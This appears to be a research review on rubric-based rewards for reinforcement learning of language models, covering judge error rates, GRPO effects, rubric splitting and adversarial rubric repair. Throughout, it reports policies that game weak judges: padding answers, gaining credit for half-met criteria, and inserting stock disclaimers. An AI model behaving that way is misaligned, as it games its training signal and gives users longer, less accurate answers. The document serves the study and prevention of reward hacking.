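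1. A criterion that an answer meets earns 0.9 points on average, and one that it misses earns 0.1. The true lead of 1 point therefore shrinks to 0.8 on average.
2. Each verdict has a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The two scores involve 20 verdicts, so the difference between them has a variance of 1.8 and a standard deviation of about 1.34.
3. The average lead is 0.8/1.34, or about 0.60 standard deviations above zero.
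4. A normal distribution puts about 28 percent of outcomes more than 0.60 standard deviations below its mean.

The normal approximation ignores ties, which are common with equal criteria. In an exact calculation, the better answer scores lower 16 percent of the time and ties 24 percent of the time. With ties broken at random, the better answer loses 28 percent of the time, the same as in the approximation.

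With 30 criteria instead of ten, a lead of one criterion is harder to detect, and the error rises to about 37 percent. With a lead of three criteria out of 30, the error is about 15 percent. A longer rubric therefore makes rankings more reliable only if the extra criteria separate the answers.

### A stray point in a group of equals

GRPO can turn a tiny error into a large update. Suppose all eight answers in a group deserve the same reward, but the judge mistakenly gives one of them d extra points. That answer is then 7d/8 above the group's mean. The standard deviation is √7 × d/8, and the answer's advantage is

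(7d/8) / (√7 × d/8) = √7, or about 2.65

The size of the error cancels out, so an error of a hundredth of a point has the same effect as an error of half a point. The answer scored too high gets the largest advantage possible in a group of eight, and the other seven each get −0.38, although they are just as good.

Such errors would be common. With ten criteria and eight answers, the judge gives 80 verdicts per group. At a 10 percent error rate, only about one group in 4,600 would have no errors. Even at 2 percent, four out of five groups would have at least one.

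A variant called Dr. GRPO reduces the problem by not dividing by the standard deviation. The stray point then produces an advantage of 7d/8, which is small if the error is small but still undeserved.

### Errors that cancel and errors that accumulate

Random errors slow training more than they misdirect it. Over 20 repeats of the ten-criterion comparison, with new random errors each time, the better answer would have the higher average score more than 99 percent of the time. Over many updates, points awarded by mistake go to different kinds of answer, so their effects tend to cancel.

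Systematic errors do not cancel out. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* points out that mistakes in grading a fixed set of answers only add noise, whereas in training any systematic mistake gives the model an incentive to exploit it. Wang and colleagues make the same distinction between noise and bias in their decomposition of a judge's score.

An ambiguous criterion can cause both random and systematic errors. Suppose a criterion asks for a "sufficiently detailed" explanation, and a long and a short answer deserve credit equally. If the judge randomly passes each of them half the time, neither length has an advantage on average. But if the judge treats length as a sign of detail, it might pass long answers 60 percent of the time and short ones 50 percent. After 20 comparisons, long answers would be ahead by 2 awards on average, with a standard deviation of about 3, so an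 experimenter checking the judge by hand would probably miss the preference. After 1,000 comparisons, they would be ahead by 100 on average, with a standard deviation of about 22.

Agreement between judges does not rule out this kind of error. If several models treat length as a sign of detail, they will all favor long answers and agree on the verdicts. The high agreement that Dixit and Hosseini found may therefore reflect shared biases as well as clear criteria.

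Purely random errors can also change what the policy learns if some criteria are noisier than others, because noise lowers what Fan and colleagues call a criterion's reward gain. The gain is 0.8 at a 10 percent error rate (0.9 minus 0.1) but only 0.4 at 30 percent (0.7 minus 0.3). At equal weights, meeting a clear criterion for a tidy layout would then raise the expected reward twice as much as meeting an unclear one for sound advice.

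### Splitting and filtering

One way to make a vague criterion clearer is to divide it into specific ones. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, describe a method from Meta that does this repeatedly:

- A language model writes criteria after reading the prompt and eight sample answers.
- If more than two of the sample answers meet a criterion, the model divides it into narrower ones.
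- A filter removes criteria that duplicate others, along with those that favor answers from a weak model, Llama3-8B, over answers from GPT-4o.
- The process stops after 15 rejected proposals, and a final step reduces the weight of criteria whose verdicts tend to coincide.

The mathematical argument for the method treats each criterion as a vote on which of two answers is better. If m criteria are equally informative and each pair has a correlation of ρ in its errors, they provide as much evidence as

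m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent criteria. Without correlation, 20 criteria count as 20. With a correlation of 0.2, seven count as about 3.2 and 20 as about 4.2, and no number of criteria can count as more than five. Splitting therefore helps little if the new criteria repeat the same mistakes. The argument also assumes that each criterion favors the better answer more often than not.

The table gives the percentage of 350 pairs of answers from JudgeBench, a test of judges, in which the judge identified the better answer.

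| Rubric | GPT-4o as judge | Llama-3.1-405B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 57.4 |
| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9 | 41.5 |
| Written with sample answers | 66.8 | 56.0 |
| Split and filtered, equal weights | 70.0 | 61.1 |
| Split and filtered, adjusted weights | 73.3 | 64.8 |

Both judges, GPT-4o and Llama, did worse with a rubric written from the prompt alone than with no rubric. For GPT-4o, most of the recovery came from showing sample answers to the model that wrote the criteria. Splitting and filtering the criteria and adjusting their weights added 6.5 points for GPT-4o and 8.8 for Llama. The source of the samples also mattered. With GPT-4o as judge, the full method scored only 62.3 when the samples came from GPT-4o alone rather than from both GPT-4o and Gemini.

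Shen and colleagues then used the rubrics as rewards to train models on 4,000 user prompts with Dr. GRPO. On BiGGen Bench, a general test of language models, Qwen3-4B rose from 77.9 to 82.8, compared with 79.2 after training on ordinary rubrics written with sample answers. Llama3.1-8B rose from 67.0 to 71.1, compared with 66.9 after training on ordinary rubrics. Shen and colleagues also emphasize that the training reward rose by up to 160 percent, compared with 10 to 20 percent for other rubrics, but these increases are hard to compare because each policy was scored on a different rubric. The test scores are better evidence, although BiGGen Bench also grades answers against written criteria.

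The filter could discard some good criteria. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that preferring the stronger model's answers can fail where people value caution, brevity or calibrated uncertainty, and recommend turning the filter off in such cases. For example, if the weaker model admits ignorance more often, the filter might remove a criterion that rewards admitting ignorance.

### Whether splitting multiplies cheap points

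The method raised the average number of criteria from 7.4 to about 20, and it splits the criteria that strong models find easy. The effect on the reward depends on the weights. In the original dose example, the correct dose is worth 5 of 12 points and the side effects 2. Suppose the criterion for side effects becomes four criteria, one for each side effect:

- **Each new criterion keeps 2 points:** side effects are worth 8 of 18 points, and the correct dose falls from 42 to 28 percent of the total.
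- **The new criteria share the original 2 points:** the correct dose stays at 42 percent.

The weights that Shen and colleagues use fall between these two cases. If k criteria always receive the same verdict, each gets 1/√k the weight of an independent criterion, so together they count as √k criteria. Four such criteria count as two instead of four. Here the side effects would be worth 4 of 14 points, and the dose would be worth 36 percent of the total. Overlapping criteria still give extra credit for easy points, but less than they would with equal weights.

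Dividing a criterion's points among its parts keeps the total fixed but can still change the incentive, as the experiment by Dixit and Hosseini suggests. They split HealthBench Professional criteria that listed several items, divided the original points equally, and had the same judge regrade the same answers. Splitting "all of the following" criteria raised scores by 18.9 points in the conversations that contained them, because answers now earned partial credit. Splitting "at least one of the following" criteria lowered scores by 8.2 to 15.9 points.

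The second kind of split can reward padding even though it lowers scores. Suppose a criterion gives 6 points for mentioning at least one of three warning signs. After mentioning one, the policy gains nothing by adding the others. If each sign earns 2 points instead, adding the other two earns 4 more. This incentive is good if the patient needs to know all three signs, but it encourages padding if one is enough.

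Splitting an "all of the following" criterion also undoes the kind of grouping that recovered some quality in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. Dixit and Hosseini recommend writing bundled requirements as separate items, but they acknowledge that "all of" may be what the physician intended. None of the splits changed the ranking of the six models they compared. Rankings in training are more sensitive because GRPO compares answers from a single policy, and the scores of those answers may differ by only a point or two.

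### Checking by rule

When a criterion has a definite answer, a program can do part of the judge's work. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* uses programs this way for most criteria. A language model extracts a value, such as a time or a position, without seeing the correct one, and the program checks it. The method prohibits turning a complex judgment into a yes-or-no value for the program to check, because the language model would still be making the judgment.

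To test this, they wrote 1,000 faulty answers, 250 of each of four types. The table shows how often criteria wrongly received credit.

| Faulty answer | With the program | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| No final answer | 11.5% | 15.1% |
| Irrelevant | 1.5% | 1.9% |
| Plausible but wrong | 5.6% | 7.1% |
| Written to fool the judge | 18.0% | 21.2% |

On ordinary answers, accuracy was nearly the same with the program (95.0 percent) as without it (95.3 percent), so testing the judge only on those answers would not show the program's benefit. Hiding the correct value from the language model mattered about as much as using the program. When the model could see the value, the rate of wrong credit for answers with no final answer rose to 15.7 percent, probably because the model sometimes copied the correct value instead of finding it in the answer.

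Whether a program checks criteria more accurately than a judge depends on the kind of wrong answer. For plausible wrong answers, the program wrongly gave credit 3.2 percent of the time, compared with 8.7 percent for the judge. For answers written to fool the judge, the program's rate was 21.4 percent and the judge's was 13.7 percent. The program uses a fixed rule to compare a value with the correct one, but a language model still chooses which value to compare, and a policy can learn to mislead that model.

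## Weak and strong judges, and what the rubric leaves out

Judges make more mistakes on answers written to fool them than on ordinary answers, and training can push a policy toward such answers even if nobody intends it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, published in May 2026 by researchers at the data company Scale AI, tracks a judge's mistakes through whole training runs and examines what happens when the judge is good but the rubric is incomplete.

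The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on RubricHub's medical and science questions. In each field, they trained one policy with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong judge, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, and kept everything else the same. To choose the judges, they had several models grade Qwen2.5-7B's answers from before this training to 1,000 questions per field, and compared the verdicts with the majority vote of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6).

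| Judge | Field | Agrees with the majority | Wrongly passes | Wrongly fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

The percentages are shares of all verdicts. Wrong passes are the more dangerous mistakes because a policy can earn points from them. They made up more than four fifths of GPT-4o-mini's mistakes in science. GPT-OSS-120B costs much more to run, which is partly why developers still use weak judges.

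### How good the reference panel is

The three stronger models also served as a reference panel, whose verdicts never affected the reward. A criterion counted toward the reference score only if all three models judged that the answer met it, while the training score used the training judge's verdicts. Both scores used the same answers, rubrics and weighted sum, so any gap between them came from the verdicts.

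The researchers checked the panel against experts on about 3,200 verdicts per field rather than assuming it was right. They measured agreement with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for passing and failing verdicts. In medicine, the panel's members scored between 79.7 and 80.9, GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3. The results in science were similar.

On this test, the strong training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, did as well as the panel's members. The panel is not necessarily right when they disagree, so some of the mistakes the study attributes to GPT-OSS-120B may be the panel's. The test also used answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, so it cannot show how well any of these models grade answers from a policy trained to score well with a judge.

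### The exploitation rate

Every 25 training steps, the researchers had the policy answer 300 test questions. They looked for new credits, meaning criteria that the training judge passed now but had failed 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the share of new credits, by weight, that the whole panel rejects:

exploitation rate = (weight of new credits that all three panel models reject) / (weight of all new credits)

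Suppose the judge newly passes three criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2. The panel accepts the 5-point criterion, splits over the 3-point one and unanimously rejects the 2-point one. The exploitation rate is 2/10, or 20 percent. The disputed criterion adds nothing to the reference score but doesn't count as exploitation either, so the researchers consider the rate a lower bound.

| Field | Weak judge, first check | Weak judge, end of training | Strong judge, throughout |
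|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% | 65% | 15–21% |
| Science | 63% | 75% | 19–28% |

The rate showed no upward trend with the strong judge, but with the weak judge, most new credit in both fields was undeserved by the end of training, at least by the panel's standard. Larger policies did no better. In repeats of the medical run with 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, the rate again started near 39 percent and rose by about 25 points.

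The starting rate of 39 percent is higher than the judge's 10.3 percent rate of wrong passes across all verdicts because it covers only new credits, which are a small and unusual group. If the judge failed 1,000 criteria at the previous check, and the policy now truly meets 70 of them while the judge wrongly passes 45 others, then 45 of the 115 new credits are wrong, or 39 percent. If learning later slows and the policy truly meets only 24 more while the judge still wrongly passes 45, the rate rises to 45 out of 69, or 65 percent, although the judge makes no more mistakes than before. A rising rate alone therefore does not prove that the policy is exploiting the judge more.

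With the weak judge, the training score kept rising while the reference score leveled off. In medicine, the reference score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and was 0.36 at step 450. Training with the weak judge thus improved the policy at first, but later increases in the training score came largely from credit that the panel did not support.

HealthBench, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, showed the same pattern. With the weak judge, the policy's score rose from 21.4 to 29.3 at step 200, then fell to 27.7 by step 450, losing about 19 percent of its gain (the paper reports 25 percent, but its scores give 19). With the strong judge, the score reached 31.9 at step 350 and was still 31.6 at step 450.

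The researchers trained each configuration only once, and their confidence intervals account for the choice of test questions but not for chance differences between training runs. The weak judge's problem appeared in both fields and at three model sizes, so it is probably real, but the exact rates could differ in another run.

### Half-met, implied and loosely matched criteria

The researchers collected 53,447 cases in which a training judge passed a criterion that the whole panel rejected. GPT-5.4 read the judge's and the panel's explanations and described each mistake in one sentence, without mentioning the subject matter. The descriptions fell into three groups, which the table illustrates with invented examples.

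| Mistake | Share | What the criterion requires | What the answer contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-met compound criterion | 36.0% | Fever and swelling as warning signs | Only fever |
| Implied content taken as stated | 34.6% | A statement that this is an emergency | Advice to call an ambulance |
| Loose matching | 29.4% | An explanation that the drug relaxes blood vessels | A remark that the drug helps the heart |

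Most half-met criteria required two things, and the judge accepted answers that met only one. This pattern made up 32.9 percent of all cases, while lists with too few items made up about 3 percent. In most cases of loose matching, the judge checked only whether the answer was on the right topic.

The cases of implied content were of two kinds. In 17.9 percent of all cases, the answer never made the required claim. In another 16.6 percent, it made the claim but left out a required reason or qualification. The second kind is hard to distinguish from a half-met criterion, since an answer that recommends a test without explaining why has also met one of two requirements. The shares therefore depend on how the model that sorted the cases separated implied content from half-met criteria.

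The ambulance example also shows that the panel can be strict, because an answer that tells a patient to call an ambulance gives the important information even if it never uses the word "emergency."

The judges had explicit instructions against the most common mistake, which was to pass a criterion with several parts when the answer met only some of them. The grading prompt made an exception for lists introduced by "such as," "for example" or "including," where an answer did not need every item. A rubric writer who uses "including" before a list of compulsory items therefore accidentally makes some of them optional.

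The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the three types made up nearly the same shares of each judge's mistakes, in both fields and throughout training. The researchers conclude that these are weaknesses of rubric grading in general, not of one model. In *MetaRubric*'s deletion test, two judges left most of their awards in place after the required content was removed, which supports this view. But GPT-5.4 described all the mistakes and was on the panel that identified them, so some of the similarity may come from how it reads answers.

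*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) also found that models still exploit stronger judges, which reason before they grade, but in different ways.

### A warning signal from the policy's own probabilities

Asking three frontier models about every criterion is expensive. The researchers therefore propose a warning signal that needs no judge, which they call the self-internalization gap. It measures how much the policy still depends on seeing the rubric:

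1. The policy receives a question together with its rubric and writes ten answers.
2. The researchers calculate the average log-probability that the policy assigns to each token of these answers when the rubric is in the prompt.
3. They repeat the calculation for the same answers with only the question in the prompt.
4. They subtract the average with the rubric from the average without it, and average the result over 300 questions.

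For example, suppose a typical token in these answers has a probability of 0.50 with the rubric and 0.40 without it. The gap is ln 0.40 − ln 0.50, or about −0.22. If training raises the probability without the rubric to 0.45, the gap shrinks to about −0.11. If the gap reached zero, the policy would be as likely to write these answers without the rubric as with it.

The signal works because even the untrained model can follow a rubric included in its prompt. Its medical answers had a reference score of 0.75 with the rubric and 0.25 without it. During training with the weak judge, the answers written with the rubric kept scoring between 0.75 and 0.83, so they provided a stable target. Answers written without the rubric should move toward this target if the policy learns what the rubric requires, but stop getting closer if it learns to exploit the judge's mistakes instead.

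In all four runs, the gap correlated with the reference score at 0.91 to 0.97 and came closest to zero within 100 steps of that score's peak. The training score peaked at or near the last checkpoint in every run, so it did not show when the reference score had peaked.

The practical benefit was small, however. In the medical runs with the weak judge, choosing the checkpoint with the highest training score lost 0.45 to 1.81 points of reference score, on what appears to be a 100-point scale, while choosing by the gap lost at most 0.13 points.

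Medical answers became 4.1 times as long with the weak judge and 2.8 times with the strong one. The gap stopped closing only with the weak judge, so longer answers don't explain the signal.

The gap measures how well a policy has internalized its rubric, so it cannot show that the rubric is incomplete. With the strong judge, the gap kept shrinking until the end of training, which suggested that nothing was wrong.

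### A strong judge and worse answers

The researchers then compared the medical policy trained with the strong judge against the untrained model on 500 questions. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained policy's answer on 85.8 percent of the questions. Without it, the panel preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4 percent.

These percentages correspond to 429 and 392 of the 500 questions. Excluding the 68 questions on which at least one comparison was a tie, the panel preferred the trained policy when judging with the rubric and the untrained model when judging without it on 304 of the remaining 432, or 70 percent. The same three models made both comparisons, so a difference in the judges' ability cannot explain the reversal.

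The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without seeing the rubric:

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Only completeness improved. The paper gives several figures for the change in overall quality, which come from different comparisons:

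| Field and training judge | Test questions | Rated by | Change in overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, strong | RubricHub | Panel average | −1.02 |
| Medicine, strong | RubricHub | GPT-5.4 | −0.94 |
| Medicine, strong | RubricHub | Gemini 3 Pro | −1.39 |
| Medicine, strong | RubricHub | Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.74 |
| Medicine, strong | HealthBench | Panel average | −0.24 |
| Medicine, strong | Comparison of all four runs | Probably GPT-5.4 | −0.95 |
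| Medicine, weak | Comparison of all four runs | Probably GPT-5.4 | −2.26 |
| Science, strong | Comparison of all four runs | Probably GPT-5.4 | −0.31 |
| Science, weak | Comparison of all four runs | Probably GPT-5.4 | −1.65 |

Replacing the weak judge with the strong one made the decline 58 percent smaller in medicine and 81 percent smaller in science. The paper's claim that the strong judge "roughly halves" the decline in both fields is fair for medicine but understates the improvement in science. Even so, the trained science policy won only 37.6 percent of its comparisons with the untrained model.

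The decline was much smaller on HealthBench's questions, and answer length is a more likely reason than HealthBench's rubrics. Training made answers 1.7 times as long on HealthBench and 2.8 times as long on RubricHub's questions. The researchers suggest that the smaller decline fits HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, which give more weight to avoiding errors. But the policy never trained on those rubrics, and the panel didn't see them when it gave these ratings, so they can't have reduced the decline.

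The instructions for judging without a rubric may also have favored the untrained model. The panel had to count false claims and score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Ryu and colleagues found that such instructions can greatly change the result. When they had GPT-5.4 compare one of their own policies with the untrained model, the policy won 14.3 percent of the comparisons with these instructions and 65.2 percent with different ones.

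The strength of the preference for the untrained model also varies between training runs. Ryu and colleagues trained the same base model on the same medical questions with a weighted sum, and GPT-5.4 preferred the trained policy in only 3.1 percent of cases. In the Scale AI study, it preferred the untrained model in 73.0 percent of cases, and so the trained policy in at most 27 percent. The studies used different training judges and training lengths, and chance may also have contributed to the gap. The direction of the result is more reliable than its size, since the judges in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also preferred the untrained model's medical answers.

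### What the rubric rewards and what it ignores

The researchers suspect that the rubrics contain too few penalties. They had a language model sort 12,956 criteria from 500 rubrics into presence criteria, which reward an answer for including something, and absence criteria, which require it to avoid errors or unwanted content. The table shows how often the untrained model and the medical policy trained with the strong judge met each type.

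| Type of criterion | Share of weight | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| List of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| **All presence criteria** | **90.2%** | **27.6%** | **42.5%** |
| Avoiding prohibited content | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
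| Verified correctness | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| **All absence criteria** | **8.6%** | **51.6%** | **49.6%** |

Some criteria in the paper's presence category check facts. About half of the weight belongs to criteria that require a specific statement, such as that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy. An answer that states the opposite fails this criterion, but false statements on other points do not lower its score.

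Scores for safety disclaimers rose the most, from 25.6 to 60.4 percent, and a policy can satisfy many of these criteria with a stock sentence. Scores for specific statements, which usually require more knowledge, rose by only 12.5 points. This pattern fits the missing-penalties explanation, but it also fits the argument in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* that a weighted sum leads a policy to collect the easiest points.

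Penalties are harder to write than rewards because a rubric writer can list the facts an answer should contain, but not every way it could mislead, ramble or sound too certain. Gunjal and colleagues nevertheless recommend negative criteria for frequent or high-risk errors, and say that factual correctness must outweigh style.

The Scale AI researchers used RubricHub data in which all the weights were positive. The RubricHub paper found that positive weights alone gave a better HealthBench score. But presence criteria also carry 76.1 percent of HealthBench's weight, so this score may show little of the harm from leaving out penalties.

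To test their explanation, the researchers compared answers to the same question across eight checkpoints. They subtracted each question's average over all checkpoints because hard questions tend to have both fewer criteria met and more errors, which would have made comparisons between questions misleading. When an answer met more presence criteria than usual for its question, it also tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to make more claims (0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20). Meeting more absence criteria was unrelated to length.

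The share of claims that were incorrect had almost no relation to presence criteria (−0.01), so the policy may have made more errors mainly because it made more claims. The number of claims also affects the panel's ratings of factual correctness, because these depend on the number of errors. A 5 means one or two minor errors, and a 3 means three or four. If one claim in 20 is wrong, an answer with 20 claims has one error on average, and an answer with 60 claims has three. The longer answer would get a lower rating, although its claims are no less accurate. Its two additional false claims could still harm a patient.

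None of this shows causation. Length and rubric scores both rise during training, so they would be correlated for the same question even if neither affected the other.

### Missing penalties or the weighted sum

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* disputes the missing-penalties explanation and attributes the worse medical answers to the weighted sum. The Scale AI study cannot settle the question because it varied the training judge but kept the same rubrics and weighted sum, so all four of its policies trained with few penalties and separate credit for each criterion. The researchers did not test a rubric with more penalties, but they name that as a next step.

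*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instead kept the training judge and the wording of the criteria fixed and varied how the scores were aggregated, with three runs per condition. Its medical results show that aggregation is at least part of the cause, but they can't rule out the criteria as another cause, because this comparison didn't vary them. Adding a criterion that answers be direct and in scope, while keeping the weighted sum, had helped almost as much as changing the aggregation.

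They also combined this criterion with other aggregation methods. The table gives the appropriateness scores for Qwen3-4B, which scored 54.1 before training.

| Aggregation | Original criteria | With the added criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| One overall score | 36.7 | 44.1 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |

The gains from the two changes nearly add up. Compared with the weighted sum on the original criteria, the added criterion alone gains 8.2 points, ProRubric alone gains 10.8, and the two together gain 17.1. If both changes repaired the same fault, making both should help little more than making one. The result is therefore good evidence that both explanations can be true, although the added criterion closely resembles the physician criteria used to measure appropriateness.

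The added criterion works mainly as a penalty for padding. The training judge failed 54.0 percent of the untrained model's answers on it. Inserting terms from the rubric into these answers raised the share to 81.7 percent, while deleting the key sentence raised it only to 57.1 percent. The criterion helped even though many of the failing verdicts were wrong. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reviewed a sample of those on the unedited answers and considered 52.0 percent unjustified.

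Ryu and colleagues tested penalties on the same base model and medical questions as the Scale AI study. In one run they gave absence criteria more weight. In another they added two general criteria to every rubric, requiring every part of an answer to be necessary and every claim to be correct. Precision in the table is the percentage of an answer that is necessary and correct.

| Reward | Preferred to the untrained model | Precision | Length (characters) |
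|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 3.1% | 25.5 | 9,195 |
| Weighted sum, heavier absence criteria | 8.5% | 24.2 | 9,106 |
| Weighted sum, two general criteria added | 4.3% | 27.6 | 8,457 |
| Coverage combined with precision | 68.0% | 53.2 | 3,533 |

The 10.6 percent that the paper's abstract gives for the coverage reward comes from a variant that adds criteria during training.

Heavier penalties and general criteria barely helped, which seems to count against the missing-penalties explanation, though a yes-or-no criterion that requires every part of an answer to be necessary is very strict. If all 16 sampled answers contain some padding, they all fail, and the criterion gives GRPO no signal. Precision is graded, so deleting one useless sentence can improve the reward.

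This may also explain why the added criterion in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* helped more. The judge passed nearly half of the untrained model's answers on it, so the criterion could often distinguish between answers in the same group.

Ryu and colleagues also changed the aggregation in the successful reward, combining coverage and precision with a harmonic mean. They then repeated the training with a simple average, which lets a gain in one make up for a loss in the other. Precision stayed high, at 55.3 compared with 46.6 for the untrained model, so the simple average did not bring back the padding. Coverage fell from 32.5 with the harmonic mean to 26.2, still above the untrained model's 22.6. Once the reward had a graded penalty for useless and false sentences, the choice of aggregation mainly affected how much of the rubric's content the answers covered.

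## Repairing a rubric before training and varying it during training

In the medical study, grouping the criteria changed how verdicts combined into a reward. Two later methods keep the weighted sum and change what goes into it. RubricArmor uses bad answers that earn full marks to revise a rubric before training. Rubric Dropout leaves the rubric as written but ignores a random part of it at each training step.

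### Bad answers with full marks

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) begins with two answers that machine-written rubrics score too highly. The first correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia, and its rubric has no criterion beyond the capital's name. The second defines convergence incorrectly, and its rubric is too vague because it requires a definition without stating what a correct one must contain.

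RubricArmor searches for such answers systematically. One language model writes the first rubric and plays all the roles below except that of the judge, GPT-4.1-mini, which grades answers as it would in training. Each round goes as follows:

1. An attacker writes a complete answer that is meant to satisfy every criterion while failing the task, and describes its flaw.
2. The judge grades the answer, and the attack continues only if it earns full marks.
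3. A quality judge, which sees neither the criteria nor the scores, decides whether the flaw is real and serious.
4. A repair model changes the rubric as little as possible so that it catches this flaw and similar ones.
5. The judge grades the same answer with the revised rubric, and the answer must now fail at least one criterion.
6. A reviewer checks that the failure really comes from the flaw, and that the revision still accepts valid answers and keeps the other useful requirements.

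Without the last check, the repair model could pass the fifth step by adding any criterion the answer happens to fail. If no revision passes both checks, the old rubric stays in place. The process ends after seven rounds, or after three consecutive rounds without an accepted revision.

The fifth step requires only that the bad answer lose some of its reward. RubricArmor weights all criteria equally, so in a rubric with five criteria, the wrong definition of convergence could still earn 80 percent of the reward, as much as a correct answer that omits one minor detail.

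The second step also misses some failures that matter in training. In the original dose example, GRPO reinforced the thorough answer with the wrong dose, but RubricArmor would not count that answer as a successful attack because it earned only 7/12. RubricArmor can add missing criteria and clarify vague ones, but it doesn't stop easy criteria from outweighing the decisive one.

The method also depends on one language model to find, confirm and repair each flaw. If that model is wrong about something, the attacker is unlikely to exploit the error, and the quality judge may reject a correct answer because of it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the quality judge's errors can end up in the revised rubric.

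### Ranking and training with repaired rubrics

The first test used nine datasets of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. A rubric scored one point when it gave the better answer a higher reward and half a point when the rewards tied. RubricArmor averaged 77.09 percent, compared with 70.11 percent for rubrics that a model wrote directly from the question. The best competing method, from *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), averaged 73.97 percent.

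The gain depended on the attacker writing an answer with a deliberate flaw. The average was 71.69 percent when the attacker only described possible flaws, and 72.80 percent when it wrote answers that satisfied the rubric but had no deliberate flaw. Longer rubrics don't explain the gain, because on JudgeBench the average number of criteria rose only from 4.36 to 4.66.

On JudgeBench, however, the choice of model mattered more than the repairs. The repairs raised accuracy from 62.10 to 73.63 percent with Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, but GLM-5.1 reached 85.40 percent without repairs and 86.29 percent with them. The better answer in each pair is the objectively correct one, so a model that can solve the problem can write the solution into the rubric. Repeated attacks may help a weaker model partly by giving it more chances to work out the solution.

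Yang, Zhang and colleagues then used the rubrics to train three small models with GRPO on 2,000 real user prompts. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 combinations of model and measure. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The win rates are adjusted for answer length on AlpacaEval and for style on Arena-Hard.

| Rubric used in training | BiGGen Bench | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | HealthBench-Hard |
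|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 68.11 | 28.93 | 53.52 | 28.91 |
| Written directly | 68.83 | 30.24 | 54.11 | 29.60 |
| Best rival in each column | 71.62 | 32.38 | 55.22 | 30.75 |
| RubricArmor | 72.05 | 33.64 | 56.60 | 32.20 |

The two exceptions were this model's win rates without those corrections, where the *Chasing the Tail* rubrics led by less than half a point. The leads over the best rival are small, and the paper doesn't report how much results vary across repeated training runs. The HealthBench-Hard result is encouraging because the physicians' criteria weren't used in training. But it is still a rubric score, so it can't rule out a decline in appropriateness.

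### Why errors at the top matter most

*Chasing the Tail* has a mathematical argument for concentrating repairs on the answers that earn the highest rewards. Suppose that the original model's answers have rewards u spread evenly between 0 and 1. Training raises the average reward but penalizes the policy for moving away from the original model, with a penalty of strength β. The ideal result of this trade-off multiplies each answer's original probability by

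e^(u/β)

and then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. The table shows the share of the policy's answers that come from different parts of the reward scale. A smaller β means a weaker penalty and therefore stronger optimization.

| Answers, by reward | Before training | After, β = 0.1 | After, β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 percent | 1% | 9.5% | 39% |
| Top 10 percent | 10% | 63% | 99% |
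| Bottom half | 50% | 0.7% | almost 0% |

If a rubric misjudges answers in the bottom half, the mistakes hardly matter because the trained policy rarely produces such answers. But if the top 1 percent consists of bad answers that exploit the rubric, they could grow to 39 percent of the policy's output. RubricArmor looks for this kind of answer.

In simulations, Zhang and colleagues reversed the reward's ranking of the best answers. The policy seemed acceptable while close to the original model but got much worse as it moved away. A reward that ranked only the top 10 percent correctly soon did almost as well as a perfect one.

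The argument assumes that the reward depends only on an answer's true quality, so two equally good answers always get the same reward. A judge that favors long or confident answers breaks this assumption. The general lesson about high-scoring answers probably still holds, but the simulations don't show how much harm such a bias would do.

Zhang and colleagues improve a rubric by giving GPT-4.1 two strong answers and asking it to add or revise criteria that tell them apart. In one example, two answers give the correct diagnosis, a dangerous blood clot near the brain, and both earn 18 of 20 points. The revised rubric also requires urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, and only one answer mentions this step. With this and other changes, the scores become 25 and 22 out of 27.

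They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on medical prompts with several versions of the rubrics. GPT-4.1 compared the trained policies' answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model:

| Answers used to revise the rubric | Wins against Qwen3-8B | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7% | 30.0 |
| One pair from a good model | 22.4% | 29.1 |
| One pair from a stronger model | 26.5% | 31.6 |
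| Four pairs from the stronger model | 31.4% | 33.5 |
| Four pairs from 16 strong models | 34.4% | 35.1 |

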